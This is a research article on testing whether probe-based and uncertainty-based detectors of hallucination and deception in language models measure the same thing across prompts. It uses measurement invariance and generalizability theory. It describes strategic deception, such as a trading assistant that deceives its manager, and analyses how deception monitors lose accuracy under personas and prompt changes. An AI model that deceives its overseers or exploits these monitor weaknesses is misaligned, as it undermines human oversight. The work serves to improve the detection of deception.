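# Testing whether hallucination and deception probes measure the same thing across prompting conditions

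## What the detectors score and what measuring the same thing means

Hallucination and deception detectors score how likely a language model's response is to be false or dishonest. One kind, the probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other kind, the uncertainty score, is computed from the model's token probabilities, the agreement among several sampled answers, or the model's stated confidence. Researchers commonly run the same detector under several conditions, such as two prompt styles or two variants of a model, and compare its accuracy in each. In doing so, they assume that a given score means the same thing in every condition.

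Psychometricians, who study tests and questionnaires, call this assumption measurement invariance and check it with a standard sequence of procedures. They developed the procedures to compare groups of people, for instance to find out whether a mathematics test works the same way in Japan as in the United States. No published study appears to have run the whole sequence on hallucination or deception detectors.

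### One drop in accuracy, three explanations

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on three language models' answers to factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, once as a helpful assistant that got the facts right and once as a persona that would get them wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper reports AUROC, which measures how well a probe's scores rank true answers against false ones. A score of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

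On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" reached an AUROC of 0.901. When the same answers, both true and false, were placed word for word behind the persona prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.328. Another probe, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe trained on a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies hardly changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

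The performance of the two detectors could have fallen for several reasons. The detectors may have got worse, with more noise around the same difference between true and false answers. The cases may have got harder, because in the original arrangement every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. Or the meaning of the score may have changed, so that a value associated with falsehood in one arrangement was associated with something else in the other.

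Noise and difficulty should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but neither has an obvious way of lowering it to 0.328, where the probe ranks about two in three pairs in the wrong order. von Klinski and colleagues suspect that many probes partly track obedience. A model playing a flat-earther obeys the prompt when it denies that the Earth is round and disobeys when it affirms it. On a separate test the team built, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.141. The probe that had hardly moved under the personas scored 0.032, so a steady AUROC across two conditions doesn't guarantee that a probe measures the same thing in both.

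Most reported drops are smaller and harder to interpret. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that one AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 under step-by-step prompting, while the model's answers became more accurate. Any of the three explanations could produce a fall of that size.

### How a probe arrives at a score

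A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* from pairs of very short conversations. In one, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The model's reply is the same true fact in both. The team recorded the activations after layer 22 of 80 on every token of that fact except the last five, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or not. They rescaled the activations to zero mean and unit variance and fitted a logistic regression to tell the "honest" ones from the "dishonest" ones. The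 fitted weights define a direction in activation space. To score a new response, the team rescaled each token's activation in the same way, projected it onto this direction, and averaged the results over the tokens.

Hallucination probes work in much the same way with different labels. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write the score of a token as

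p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Their labels came from another language model with web search, which looked up the names, dates and citations in each response and marked the ones it could not support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, so some of the error in any accuracy figure belongs to the labels and not to the probe.

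In both procedures, the regression finds whatever direction best separates two sets of activations, whether or not that direction represents falsehood. In the honesty pairs, every reply is true and the sets differ only in the instruction. The probe that fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers shared one prompt was trained on such pairs, which helps explain the drop. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that their probe often gave high scores to honest replies when the scenario was related to deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training data.

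### Three families of uncertainty score

Uncertainty scores need no labelled training examples. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three families.

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%. This takes little computation and works on models whose internals are closed, but the answer can be unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks with many steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

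A second kind of detector uses token probabilities. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a response made of improbable tokens suggests that the model was unsure. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were on average, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) points out that such scores take a single pass through the model.

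The remaining family costs more, because it requires several answers to the same question. If the model gives distinct answers v with frequencies P(v), the entropy

U = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. Nan and colleagues describe a question about a flashlight on which ten samples split five to five between two options, which comes to one bit of entropy if the logarithm has base 2. A refinement, semantic entropy, first groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as disagreement. The expense doesn't always pay: on long texts from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy and 0.87 for their linear probe.

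Entropy is a property of the question, so the score is the same whichever of the ten flashlight answers the user received. Other consistency scores compare the alternatives with the answer the model gave, so they can differ between two answers to the same question. This difference matters for comparisons.

### Hallucination, lie and strategic deception

All of these scores concern responses that may mislead, but responses mislead for different reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could write the same sentence for three different reasons. It may lack the information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have contrary evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective,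 such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

A hallucination, in the sense used from here on, is a false statement that the model does not know to be false. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model believes. Strategic deception is something else again. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, and they separate it both from honest error and from saying false things without any intent to deceive. For Shi and colleagues, the label requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way of advancing it, and that it chose the output on that basis. (Usage varies. The same authors treat hallucination as the low end of a spectrum of deception.)

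Lying and strategic deception overlap, but either can occur without the other. A model prompted to play a flat-earther may state claims it takes to be false with no aim beyond following the prompt. A trading assistant that omits an insider tip from its report may deceive its manager without writing a false sentence.

Calling a statement a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as whatever it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they checked by sampling five answers per question. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a belief always persists when the prompt changes.

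The distinction affects what a detector can pick up. In one part of their training data, von Klinski and colleagues instructed models to answer simple questions wrongly, and the models then gave the wrong answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two candidate answers. A score based on those probabilities would rate the lie as a very confident answer. The same score might do well on hallucinations, where the model is unsure. So it is an open empirical question, in any given condition, whether a perplexity score and a lie probe reflect one underlying quantity or two.

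### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a probe gives three lies scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three honest responses scores of 6, 3 and 2. A monitor that flags everything above 5 catches two of the three lies, a true positive rate of 67%. It also flags one of the three honest responses, a false positive rate of 33%.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. Of the nine pairs of one lie and one honest response, one is in the wrong order (the lie at 4 and the honest response at 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

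If a new prompt adds 4 points to all six scores, their order and the AUROC stay the same. But the lowest score is now 6, so the monitor flags everything and both rates rise to 100%. Two conditions can therefore have the same AUROC but need different thresholds.

Most of what a deployed monitor reads is innocent, so researchers often fix a low false positive rate and report the true positive rate at that threshold. The true positive rate can be low even when the AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of positive cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Probes applied outside their training distribution can do worse on both measures. Those in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 for deception and caught between 2% and 8% of cases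 at a 1% false positive rate.

The choice of negative examples used to set the threshold also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that threshold, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. When they read the activations two layers later, it caught almost none in either of their insider-trading datasets, although it still distinguished deceptive from honest replies there reasonably well.

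Calibration applies to scores meant as probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers to which it attaches 80% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Good calibration does not imply good ranking. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Nan and colleagues found a milder case on grade-school mathematics problems answered by Llama3-8B. Perplexity and agreement among samples had almost the same calibration error (0.056 and 0.054), but their AUROCs were 0.694 and 0.891.

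### Meredith's definition

None of these accuracy figures settles whether a score means the same thing in two conditions. For that one needs a definition of "the same thing", and the usual one comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. With s for a detector's score, η for the latent variable and g for the condition, it reads

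F(s | η, g) = F(s | η) for all values of s, η and g.

F is the distribution function, the probability of a score no higher than s. The latent variable η is the unobserved quantity that several detectors are supposed to reflect, roughly how false or dishonest the response really is. The equation means that the score distribution at a given level of η is the same in every condition, so once η is known, knowing which prompt the model received does not help predict the score.

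The definition allows responses to be more dishonest in some conditions than in others. A prompt that makes a model lie more will raise the detector's scores, as it should. Meredith in fact assumes that group membership and the latent variable are related.

The definition requires responses at the same level of η to have the same distribution of scores under every prompt. If equally honest replies tend to score 4 points higher under the new prompt, invariance has failed. The high scores that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw on honest replies in deception-related scenarios look like a failure of this kind, if those replies were as honest as the ordinary chat. A change in the spread of scores also violates invariance. Meredith gives the example of hiring, where equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection if the test is noisier for one group. Equally honest responses would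 likewise have different chances of crossing a monitor's threshold.

However, invariance can't establish which concept the probes measure. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, stress the difference between a latent variable, which is a mathematical object that an analyst creates from the scores, and the theoretical concept it is supposed to represent. Several probes that all track obedience, in every condition and to the same degree, would satisfy the definition of measuring the same thing without measuring dishonesty.

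Researchers have applied the definition to language models before, with the models as test-takers. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models standard personality questionnaires and found that they often agreed that they were both introverted and extraverted. The five personality factors that structure human answers did not appear in the models' answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, conclude that comparisons between populations are valid only if invariance holds. With detectors, the responses are the test-takers and the detectors are the questions.

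### The layout and the measurement model

Each row of the data is a question and its response, each column is a detector, and each group of rows is a prompting condition. The table below uses made-up scores in arbitrary units. A higher score from any detector means a more suspect response.

| Condition | Question and response | Probe | Perplexity | Disagreement among samples | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
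| Prompt A | Question 1, true answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt A | Question 2, false answer | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Prompt B | Question 1, true answer | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt B | Question 2, false answer | 11 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The table includes a label for whether each answer is true, which is required to compute AUROC. The analyst infers the latent variable η without this label, from how the four columns vary together.

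For each detector in each condition, the measurement model is a straight line plus noise:

s = τ + λη + ε.

The intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero. The loading λ is the change in the score per unit of η. The residual ε, with variance θ, is the part of the score that the latent variable does not explain. Wu and colleagues present the same equation as an ordinary regression whose predictor is unobserved.

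Suppose that under prompt A the probe has intercept τ = 1 and loading λ = 2. A response at η = 3 then has an expected score of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If prompt B raises the intercept to 5, the expected score of every response rises by 4 points, so this one's becomes 11. If prompt B instead halves the loading to 1, this response's expected score falls to 4, and the gap in expected score between responses at η = 0 and η = 3 shrinks from 6 points to 3.

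With one detector there is no way to tell a shift of the intercept from a real change in the responses. The average score equals τ plus λ times the average η, so a rise of 4 points could come from an intercept that went up by 4 or from responses that really are 2 units more dishonest. Other detectors can break the tie. If the responses had become more dishonest under prompt B, all the columns with a positive loading should have risen. In the table only the probe's column rises appreciably, which points to its intercept. (The argument leans on the other columns having stayed put for the right reason, and a prompt that disturbed all four detectors in the same direction would defeat it.)

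Psychometricians test the model in levels, each of which adds a requirement:

- Configural invariance requires the same number of latent variables, and the same pattern of detectors reflecting them, in every condition.
- Metric invariance requires configural invariance and equal loadings λ across conditions.
- Scalar invariance requires metric invariance and equal intercepts τ across conditions.

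An analyst can also check each detector or question separately for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between conditions in how the detector or question behaves among cases matched on the latent variable. Non-uniform DIF corresponds to unequal loadings and uniform DIF to unequal intercepts, as *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* explains for a patient questionnaire.

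Scalar invariance is still weaker than Meredith's definition, which covers the whole distribution of scores and therefore the residual variance θ as well. Wu and colleagues argue that the residual variances must also be equal, a level known as strict invariance. They cite a review of invariance studies in applied psychology in which 99% of the studies examined the loadings but only 12% examined the intercepts, the parameter that changed in the constructed table.

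## Designing the comparison and choosing enough prompts

Some of the choices an analyst must make before collecting scores determine what a test of detector invariance can find.

### The latent variable and the detectors

The analyst starts by stating what η is, because no statistical test can determine this afterwards. Suppose a model writes that the Earth is flat, once while playing a persona and once out of confusion. If η is the falsity of the statement, both responses have the same η, and a probe that scores the persona's response higher violates invariance. If η is dishonesty, the persona's response may have the higher η, so the same difference in scores could be correct.

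The comparison then needs at least four detectors. With three, the scores in one condition supply three variances and three covariances, while a model with one latent variable η, whose scale is fixed by convention, has three loadings and three residual variances to estimate. With six numbers for six unknowns, the model fits almost any data, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Four detectors supply ten numbers for eight unknowns, so the model's fit can be tested.

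The detectors should also work in different ways. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes built from prompts about evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Using four of these would be little better than using one, and any error they shared would be mistaken for η. A probe, a perplexity score, disagreement among samples and stated doubt have less in common. But such a mixture may reflect two latent variables, because a model can lie with great confidence. Each variable would then need its own set of detectors.

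### Pairing the questions

Every question should appear under every prompt with its wording unchanged. If the analyst asked easy questions under prompt A and obscure ones under prompt B, a difference in scores could come from the questions. Pairing the same questions across prompts removes that explanation. The model may still get more questions right under one prompt, but that is compatible with invariance.

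Pairing complicates the statistics. Two responses to the same question resemble each other more than two responses picked at random, so 200 questions under ten prompts do not amount to 2,000 independent observations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists several remedies for such clustered data, including multilevel models and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Here, each cluster is a question and all the responses to it.

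### Prefilled or self-generated responses

A researcher can let the model write its own answer under each prompt, or prefill the response. Prefilling means inserting fixed text into the model's turn and recording activations and token probabilities as the model processes it.

Using the same answer text under both prompts gives the cleaner test. For example, the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can be placed after each prompt. If η is falsity, it is equal in the two conditions by construction, so a systematic difference in a detector's score is a failure of invariance, and the analyst doesn't have to infer η from the other detectors. Von Klinski and colleagues used this setup when they placed identical answers after a persona prompt.

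The argument is weaker if η is dishonesty, because the model did not choose the sentence. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's activations differ between choosing to lie and reproducing existing text. In the paper's alternative to ready-made responses, the model wrote its own truthful and deceptive versions, and another language model checked them. This produced a verified pair for about 90% of the prompts.

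*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides direct evidence that models process their own text differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five large chat models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy) at about 70 billion. A model's entropy also rose when it read text it had written under a different persona.

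If a researcher collects answers under the ordinary assistant prompt and then places them after a persona prompt, a token-entropy score will probably rise for reasons unrelated to falsehood, and the rise will look like an intercept shift. Probes may be affected too. Asvin G. and Lindsey held the model and chat format fixed and found that the activation patterns associated with different levels of entropy lay in almost perpendicular directions for the model's own text and for another model's. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* crosses this boundary by training probes on prefilled facts and evaluating them on responses that the model generated. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models can report that a response was prefilled.

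A reasonable design runs the invariance test on fixed responses, then repeats it on self-generated ones to see whether the result holds for the responses a monitor would process. The fixed responses should come from neither condition, for instance from another model, so that the tested model didn't write them under either prompt. This reduces the mismatch between conditions but doesn't remove it, because the text may still be less like the model's own output under one prompt than under the other. The choice between fixed and self-generated responses doesn't affect a score such as the entropy over ten sampled answers, because the model generates those samples itself either way.

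### Layer, tokens and chat template

The analyst also has to probe the same layer under every condition. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Truth became readable at much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts.

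An analyst who picks the best layer separately in each condition may be comparing probes that measure different things. It is safer to choose the layer in one condition, using a test that includes negated statements, and keep that layer for all conditions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the layer explained only 2.7% of the variance in accuracy on Gemma 2 9B and 5.8% on Llama 3.3 70B, which seems to contradict this advice. But the Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it provides little evidence about earlier layers.

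The same goes for token pooling, the rule for combining scores or activations across a response. Averaging over all tokens and reading only the last one can give different results, and the average also depends on response length. Chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins, are a further problem when the conditions are different models. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that Llama's marker for the start of the assistant's turn takes up several tokens and Gemma's is short, so "three tokens before the answer" refers to a different kind of token in each model. The pooling rule should identify a position by its role in the template.

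### Frozen and refitted probes

The probe can also be either frozen, meaning it is trained in one condition and applied unchanged to the others, or refitted, meaning it is trained separately in each condition.

Only the frozen probe can show whether the instrument works the same way across conditions. A linear probe's raw score is w·h + b, where h is the activation. If prompt B adds the same vector d to every activation, the frozen probe's scores all change by w·d, which the analyst can see as a shift in the intercept. A refitted probe learns a new constant, b − w·d, and its scores come out as before. If prompt B instead halves the distance between the activations of true and false answers, the gap between the frozen probe's scores also halves, which is a smaller loading. A refitted probe can compensate with larger weights. Refitting thus gives each condition its own scale and removes the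 differences that tests of equal loadings and intercepts are meant to detect.

Standardization can cause the same problem without the analyst noticing. If the analyst centers the activations with a mean computed separately under prompt B, the subtraction removes d and in effect partly refits the "frozen" probe. The mean and standard deviation must also come from the training condition.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a problem had a derivable answer, with positive scores meaning that it did, and then applied it unchanged after further reinforcement learning of the model. The probe had been 99% accurate on the original model. In ten of the later models, problems without a derivable answer had mean scores between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff. Problems with one scored between +22 and +27, so the probe still ranked the two groups well, with an AUROC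 of 0.92 to 0.99. Refitting the probe would have hidden the shift by placing a new cutoff between the groups. The pattern resembles a raised intercept, but a single detector can't rule out a real change in how the models represent these problems.

A refitted probe tests whether the information is still present in a form that a linear probe can read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the course of training on a coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered roughly half of the frozen probe's drop. The paper warns against attributing one part of the drop to a rotated direction and the rest to lost information.

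Refitting can also create differences between conditions. Jayabahu studied a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He fitted probes for the true bit on Llama-3.1-8B's conversations with allies and tested them on its conversations with rivals, using different variants of the system prompt. When he refitted the probe for each of 14 variants, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted on a fifteenth variant and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Under one variant, both probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

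The ally conversations cannot show which probe is right about truth, because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same there, and a regression may learn either. Refitted probes can also outperform frozen ones. When Jayabahu took probes from the game where the prompt states the bit and applied them where the model has to work it out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. He did not test whether freezing probes from a different reference prompt would have changed the results. An analyst can guard against dependence on one reference prompt by building probes from several prompts, freezing all of them, and reporting refitted probes alongside.

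### Is a prompt a group or a source of error?

So far we have treated each prompt as a condition, and compared conditions the way psychometrics compares groups of people. Lin takes a different view, requiring measurement invariance for comparisons between humans and models, or between models, but treating comparisons across variants of a prompt as a matter of reliability. On this view, if trivial changes of wording alter a model's scores, the instrument is unreliable, and the researcher should measure the instability and reduce it. But Lin acknowledges in a note to the same workflow that invariance may also be needed when researchers compare "systematically varied prompt populations".

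The choice between the two views depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a probe works equally well with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, averaging over the two conditions would hide any difference between them, so they are groups and call for an invariance test. If the researcher wrote "Think step by step" but could as well have written "Reason carefully before you answer," the wording is one draw from a large population. The claim isn't about that particular wording, so it makes sense to average over many.

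*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, gives a test for which wordings belong to one population. Changing the order of the instructions or the role description gives another version of the same prompt, but adding a scoring criterion creates a different instrument because it changes what the model measures.

Most detector studies need both treatments. For example, a study could use ten wordings of the direct prompt and ten of the step-by-step prompt, with the same questions under all twenty. The invariance test compares the two conditions, and the variation among wordings within each condition shows how much of the difference could come from wording alone. With only one wording per condition, a difference in intercepts might be due to the step-by-step reasoning or to the particular wording used to request it.

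In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They crossed five personas, which were supposed to change the answers, with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the question and the symbols for the answer options. For a substantial share of questions, these four components, which should have made no difference, explained more of the variation than the personas did. A study of detectors could use the same design, replacing the personas with true and false answers.

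### The generalizability coefficient

How many wordings are enough? Generalizability theory, which psychometricians developed in the 1970s, answers by splitting the variance of a score among its sources. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applies it to studies that give each model a score from a probe and then rank the models. With k prompts and n blocks of questions, the coefficient is

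Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

It runs from 0, where the ranking is all error, to 1, where another sample of prompts and questions would give the same ranking. The terms are:

- σ²ₘ, the variance between models once one has averaged over all prompts and questions. This is the signal.
- σ²ₘw, the extent to which different prompts rank the models differently. Averaging over k prompts divides it by k.
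- σ²ₘᵢ, the extent to which different questions rank the models differently. Averaging over n blocks of questions divides it by n.
- σ²ᵣ, the remaining variance, which shrinks with both.

A prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount does not affect Eρ², because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A related coefficient, Φ, adds the variance due to prompts and questions themselves to the denominator, so it is never higher than Eρ². Φ is the coefficient to use when the level of a score matters, such as when scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

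The object m can be something other than a model. In Kishore's simulated example, the objects are 120 written responses, rated by three language models under four prompts. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt was about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. The variance between responses was 1.089 and the error variance for a single rating was 0.386, so the coefficient was 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Only 0.108 of the error variance came from differences between runs, so five runs of one model with one prompt raised the coefficient only to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

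Scores can have a high coefficient without being valid. Kishore gave all the simulated raters a preference for longer responses, and because they shared it, the formula counted it as signal. A lie detector that tracked response length under every prompt could likewise have a high coefficient.

### Noël's 36 prompt pairs

Noël studied probes for evaluation awareness, which are supposed to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Each probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Other researchers have used the same method for truthfulness and refusal, so the results are relevant to lie detection, although the study included no lie-detection probes.

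The study paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 prompt pairs, and wrapped the descriptions around identical task text. Each pair produced one probe per model. Each probe's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, on 400 items labelled as test or ordinary use. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

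Larger models seemed more aware of being tested only with some prompts. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 prompt pairs and negative for 15. One description of a monitored trial gave +0.94 when Noël contrasted it with an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 with a private everyday chat. Chaudhary et al. and Manek had earlier published correlations of opposite sign, both within this range.

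A correlation over four models is fragile, so the spread across pairs could be noise. To check, Noël split the scoring items into random halves and computed each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for the halved number of items, so a given pair tends to produce the same trend on new items. The 36 pairs were written for this test and may vary more than the prompts researchers use in practice. The two published values fall inside the pairs' range, which partly answers this objection, but Noël accepts that the size of the prompt effect is specific to this set.

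The probe directions also differed much more between prompt pairs than within a pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two probes from the same prompt pair, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two probes from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (0.9925). This stability is partly due to the design, in which the surrounding text never changes. With contrast sets that Manek released, where the wording varies from item to item, one item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

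In the variance analysis, 0.8% of the variance in the scores was due to the model. For one prompt pair and one block of items, Eρ² was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. Noël later repeated the experiment on two more families of models and recomputed the Qwen2.5 figures in the same way for comparison:

| Model family | Sizes | Correlation with size, lowest to highest | Variance due to the model | Eρ² | σ²ₘw as a multiple of σ²ₘᵢ |
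|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In all three families, whether the trend is positive or negative depends on the prompt, and changing the prompt alters the ranking of models more than changing the items does. The sizes of these effects vary too much to apply to another study.

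Choices that published descriptions leave out made an even larger difference. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with one published description, that differed in details such as which layers entered the maximum, whether the average skipped tokens containing only spaces, and how the file marked line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point, changing the line-break characters reversed the sign of a main result. An analyst comparing conditions should therefore run them all through one pipeline and publish its code.

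### Nine prompts or fifty-six

Noël's results show that adding prompts raises the coefficient far more than adding questions. The limits he reports for Qwen2.5 imply that σ²ₘw is roughly 46 times σ²ₘ, and σ²ₘᵢ is roughly 3.4 times σ²ₘ. With one prompt pair and unlimited questions, only σ²ₘ and σ²ₘw remain in the denominator, and the coefficient is 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021, barely above the 0.018 from a single block. With unlimited prompts and the study's four blocks of items, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. Adding questions is therefore worthwhile only once there are enough prompts to shrink the σ²ₘw term.

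Researchers conventionally aim for a coefficient of 0.80. Given the measured variance between the Qwen2.5 models, a study with four blocks of items can't reach 0.80, however many prompts it uses. Noël nevertheless gives two figures for the number of prompts a study would need.

The lower figure, about 9, applies if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 AUROC across the four models, but the span shrinks to 0.023 when each model's score is averaged over all 36 pairs. The assumption is generous, since much of the published span may come from the choice of prompt. The higher figure, 56, comes from an analysis that treats the two halves of a prompt pair as separate sources of error, and it counts only descriptions of a test. Both figures are for ranking models, and a study that reports levels would need more.

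The estimates of 9 and 56 rest on four models from one family, which leaves three degrees of freedom for the variance between models. The requirement of 10 for OLMo-2 uses that family's own measured variance, but it also rests on only four models. None of these numbers is reliable enough to serve as a standard for lie detectors.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* provides the closest figures for deception. The choice of system prompt explained most of the variance in accuracy, and its share was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B as on Gemma 2 9B. Each analysis covers a single model, so neither shows how much prompts would change the ranking of models, which is the term that dominates Noël's result. The figures also concern the prompts used to build a probe. Freezing the probe holds those constant, but the wordings under which it scores responses are a separate source of variance. A team planning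 a comparison would do best to estimate both sources of variance in a pilot study, with perhaps ten wordings per condition and several frozen probes, and put its own estimates into the formula.

### Controls for surface text and for chance

Noël also ran two controls that a comparison of detectors could use. One measures how much of the task a program could solve from the words alone. In the set of 400 items, the tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the rest were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. It scored 0.515 with shuffled labels, and text length alone gave 0.595. Any probe that responds to question format will therefore do well on these items, whether or not it detects awareness of being tested.

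The other control measures what a meaningless probe would score. Noël took the 204 contrasting pairs behind Manek's probes, reversed a random selection of them so that the labels "test" and "ordinary use" became meaningless, and built a direction from the result. Even this direction scores well above zero, because the score is a maximum over many layers. Across four models and two prompt formats, it reached 70% to 116% of the published values. Using this score as a floor, the published probes beat it by two standard deviations for one model under one format and for two other models under the other. Noël also built his own probes for evaluation awareness and refusal, and 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the floor.

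Unlike some published results, the correlation between score and model size that Chaudhary and colleagues found across 15 models largely held up. It dropped only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the part due to picking the best layer, although he could not run the shuffled-label control on their models.

For lie detectors, the analyst should run both the shuffled-label control and the word-counting control separately in each condition. Suppose a probe's AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.78 between two prompts, while the AUROC of a shuffled-label probe rises from 0.55 to 0.63. Both rise by 0.08, so the improvement is not evidence that the probe detects lies better under the new prompt. If the same true and false answers appear under both prompts, a word-counting classifier that reads only the answers has the same AUROC in both. The wording of the answers alone then cannot explain a difference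 between the conditions, though it can still explain why the probe does well in each of them.

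## Checking that a detector tracks the same concept in each condition

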